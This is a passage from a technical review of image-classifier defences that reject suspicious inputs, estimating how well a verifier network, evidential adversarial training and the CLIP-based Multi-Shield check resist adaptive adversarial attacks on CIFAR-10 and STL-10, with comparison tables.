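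The second term doesn't quite match an attacker's goal. The system accepts the image only if the verifier also favours $r$, but this term is just as low if the classifier predicts "cat" and the verifier predicts "deer". So some of the training effort goes into images the system would have rejected anyway. In the tests, each attack targets the score of the detector it is meant to evade.

The table shows how many successful attacks on CIFAR-10 the system accepted. The four comparison scores are the classifier's confidence, an "energy" score computed from all its logits, the distance of its activations from the class averages, and the output of a logistic regression on its activations.

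| Rejection stage | Attack | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | PGD, 8/255 | 57.2% |
| Verifier | APGD (PGD with automatic step sizes), 8/255 | 57.5% |
| Verifier | AutoAttack images refined with PGD, 8/255 | 57.1% |
| Verifier | Carlini–Wagner style, $L_2$ distance 3.0 | 95.6% |
| Confidence | PGD, 8/255 | 99.4% |
| Energy | PGD, 8/255 | 99.3% |
| Distance from class averages | PGD, 8/255 | 100% |
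| Logistic regression | PGD, 8/255 | 98.0% |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from training on joint attacks. In a separate comparison, removing that training raised the share of PGD attacks the verifier accepted from 53.8% to 99.8%. Removing only the camouflage term lowered that share to 51.1%, so the term made detection slightly worse, but it improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images.

The three $L_\infty$ results are within half a point of each other, which suggests that more careful step sizes or better starting points wouldn't help the attacker much. But all three attacks finish with a similar gradient search against the same score, so an attack with a better objective might still do more damage.

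### What the 57% implies

The 57% covers only successful targeted attacks on correctly labelled images, so readers have to estimate robust accuracy with rejection from the other published figures.

Of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the classifier labels about 930 correctly. The attack reaches its target on at least 96.4% of those, and the system accepts 57.2% of the resulting images. The system therefore accepts a wrong label for between 513 and 532 images. For the other 398 to 417 or so, the attack fails or the system rejects the result. The system also rejects about 56 of the 1,000 clean images, some of which may be among those 398 to 417. The estimated robust accuracy with rejection is therefore between 34% and 42%.

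Even this is probably too high. An attacker who doesn't care which wrong answer is accepted can try all nine wrong classes and keep whichever works. The published figures don't show how much this would help, because an attack that fails on an image for one target class may fail for the others too.

An adversarially trained classifier without a rejection stage does better under attack. Pang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, the same type of network as the classifier and the verifier here, and it kept 48.6% accuracy under AutoAttack while answering every input. Such networks do worse on clean images, though. They label about 83% of them correctly, while the system with the verifier gets somewhere between 87% and 93% right after rejections. For a service that is rarely attacked, the verifier might be the better choice. (The top classifier in the RobustBench ranking beats both on robustness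 and matches the undefended classifier on clean images, but it's much larger and used extra training data.)

The verifier is close to an adversarially trained classifier, since it learns to recover the labels of attacked images, and it labels 85.7% of clean images correctly. Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't compare their defence with the obvious alternative of using the verifier alone with a confidence threshold, so it isn't clear that using both networks works better.

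Unlike the RADAR result, the estimate easily passes the check from Tramèr's theorem, because it implies a classifier with at most 42% robust accuracy at 4/255, and classifiers with much higher robust accuracy exist. A modest claim like this one is easier to believe. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also reported their attack success rates and the bad $L_2$ result in November 2026, which made the estimate possible.

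The $L_2$ result on CIFAR-10 may also partly reflect the large budget. A distance of 3.0 is six times the usual $L_2$ budget for CIFAR-10 and, like the $L_2$ budget in the CCAT tests, it allows every change that the $L_\infty$ budget does. This extra freedom should help an attacker whatever the verifier was trained on. The results for STL-10, a dataset of 96 × 96 pixel photographs, fit this explanation. At full size, the 8/255 budget allows an $L_2$ distance of up to 5.2 on these images, so 3.0 is a relatively small budget. The system accepted 37.6% of the $L_2$ attacks on STL-10, compared with 51.3% of the PGD attacks. Tests at several $L_2$ distances, starting from 0.5, would show how much of the failure on CIFAR-10 comes from the norm and how much from the budget.

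### A benchmark that attacks only the label

Some recent work measures rejection under attack, but its attacks don't target the rejection stage. The July 2026 benchmark by Sournac and colleagues compares six adversarial training methods with a new one, *evidential adversarial training*. The new network outputs an amount of evidence for each class. To get probabilities, the system adds one to each amount and divides each result by their total. With ten classes, 90 units for "cat" and none for the others give "cat" a probability of 91/100, while two units give it 3/12. The system rejects an input if the probabilities are spread too evenly (high entropy). During training, an attack tries to change the evidence as much as possible, and the network learns to keep it stable.

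Sournac and colleagues test with AutoAttack and use PGD at 20 and 100 steps as a check. All three attacks search for inputs that the classifier mislabels. Neither the paper nor its supplement describes a test attack that also tries to lower the entropy, so the tests in effect assume an attacker who doesn't know that the system can reject inputs.

AutoAttack also gives the rejection stage a much easier task than its real one. As Pang and colleagues point out, AutoAttack returns an altered image only when it succeeds, and otherwise returns the clean original. The rejection stage then has to separate wrong answers, many of which may lie just past the decision boundary, from right answers on clean images. Pang's ResNet-18 had 48.6% accuracy under AutoAttack without rejection and 84.3% on the inputs it accepted. With PGD, which returns an attacked image every time, rejecting by confidence raised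 the accuracy of a similar network only from 53.6% to 57.2%.

The benchmark shows the same pattern. The table gives the AUGRC (lower is better) on attacked CIFAR-10 images with one type of data augmentation. "Weight perturbation" means training also disturbs the network's parameters.

| Training method | AutoAttack | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 12.20% | 15.54% |
| TRADES with weight perturbation | 11.17% | 13.41% |
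| Evidential adversarial training | 10.42% | 13.14% |

AutoAttack is the stronger attack on the label. Averaged over all the types of augmentation, it leaves the evidential networks with about 56% accuracy, four points less than PGD does. Yet rejection seems to work *better* against it. Under PGD, the evidential method's lead over TRADES shrinks from 0.75 points to 0.27. (Its results on clean images also differ slightly between the two tests, so its two figures may not be exactly comparable.)

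An attack on the entropy would be easy to add. Entropy is almost zero when one class has a probability near 100%, so the tester can reuse the attack for confidence thresholds described earlier. The attack should make every method's AUGRC worse, and it might change how the methods rank.

Even without that attack, the results support a claim about classification, which is that the evidential networks keep 55.4% to 56.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 87% to 88% on clean images. A rejection stage can't create new wrong answers, so it can lower robust accuracy by at most the share of clean images it rejects. If AutoAttack missed few successful attacks, a threshold that rejects 5% of clean images would leave robust accuracy with rejection at 50% or more. The upper limit is the clean accuracy of about 88%. Where it lies in that range depends on how well the entropy resists attack, which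 nobody has measured.

### Agreement with a vision-language model

*Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models* (Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2025) describes Multi-Shield, a system that compares an image classifier's answer with that of CLIP, a different kind of model that picks the short description, such as "Picture of a parrot", that best matches the image. If the two models choose the same class, the system gives that answer. Otherwise, it rejects the image.

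The system has no threshold, so designers can't adjust its false positive rate directly. It classifies a clean image correctly only when both models do, so its clean accuracy can't exceed that of the weaker model. This could lower clean accuracy considerably on datasets where CLIP is much less accurate than the classifier.

The rejection score is the gap between CLIP's best match and its match for the classifier's answer:

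$$R(x) = \max_i h_i(x) - h_j(x)$$

where $h_i$ measures how well the image fits the description of class $i$, and $j$ is the class the classifier chose. The adaptive attacker knows both models and looks for an image within the budget that the classifier mislabels and for which $R$ is zero, so that CLIP gives the same wrong answer. Villani and colleagues ran AutoAttack both in its ordinary form and in an adaptive version. Their experiments cover six datasets and thirteen classifiers, and they report that the check makes adversarially trained classifiers more robust.

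Some of that robustness comes from the classifier alone. If no allowed change to an image makes the classifier give a wrong answer, the system can't accept one either. CLIP helps only when the classifier can be fooled, and only if CLIP doesn't give the same wrong label. The CLIP versions used for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had image encoders with ordinary training or fine-tuning, so they may offer little resistance to an attacker who targets them directly.

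While the classifier still gives the right answer, an attack whose objective is to lower $R$ pushes CLIP towards that answer too, when the attacker needs to push it away. As with Yin's defence, a tester can avoid this by choosing the wrong class in advance and pushing both models towards it.

### The tests side by side

The table's last column gives the strongest claim each test supports, which is sometimes weaker than the designers' claim. The figures are for CIFAR-10. The table also includes the 2025 detector of Yun and colleagues, from the section on joint attacks. At a false positive rate of 5%, about 21% of the images the classifier had labelled correctly survived their strongest attack, compared with 43% to 45% for the verifier under its targeted PGD attack.

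| Defence | Attacker's knowledge | Part attacked | Norm and budget | Metric | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAT, Stutz and colleagues | Perfect | Confidence in a wrong class | $L_\infty$ 0.03 and 0.06; $L_2$, $L_1$ and $L_0$ | Error among inputs that can pass the threshold | At most 28% robust accuracy with rejection at 8/255, after later attacks |
| Rectified confidence, Pang and colleagues | Perfect | Classifier and score | $L_\infty$ 8/255; smallest $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ change | Accuracy on accepted inputs; distance | About as robust as a plain confidence threshold |
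| CPR, Chen and colleagues | Perfect | Full pipeline, including forced rejection | $L_\infty$ 8/255 and 16/255 | Robustness curve and total robust loss | At most 57% robust accuracy with rejection at 8/255 |
| RADAR, Lapid and colleagues | Perfect | Classifier and detector | $L_\infty$ up to 16/255 | Attack success at 5% false positives | Catches attacks like those it trained on |
| Yun and colleagues | Perfect | Classifier and detector | $L_\infty$ 8/255 | Share of correctly labelled images that survive | At most about 21% of those images survive |
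| Verifier, Vashagh and Razavi-Far | Perfect | Classifier and verifier, one target class | $L_\infty$ 8/255; $L_2$ 3.0 | Share of successful attacks accepted | An estimated 34% to 42% robust accuracy with rejection at 8/255, probably less |
| Evidential training, Sournac and colleagues | No knowledge of the rejection stage | Classifier only | $L_\infty$ 8/255; $L_2$ 128/255 | Accuracy; AUGRC | About 56% accuracy at 8/255 without rejection; unknown benefit from rejection |
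| Multi-Shield, Villani and colleagues | Perfect | Classifier and CLIP | Fixed budget; CIFAR-10 classifiers mostly trained for $L_\infty$ | Robustness with and without the check | The check can help a robust classifier; the benefit depends on how well CLIP resists a joint attack |
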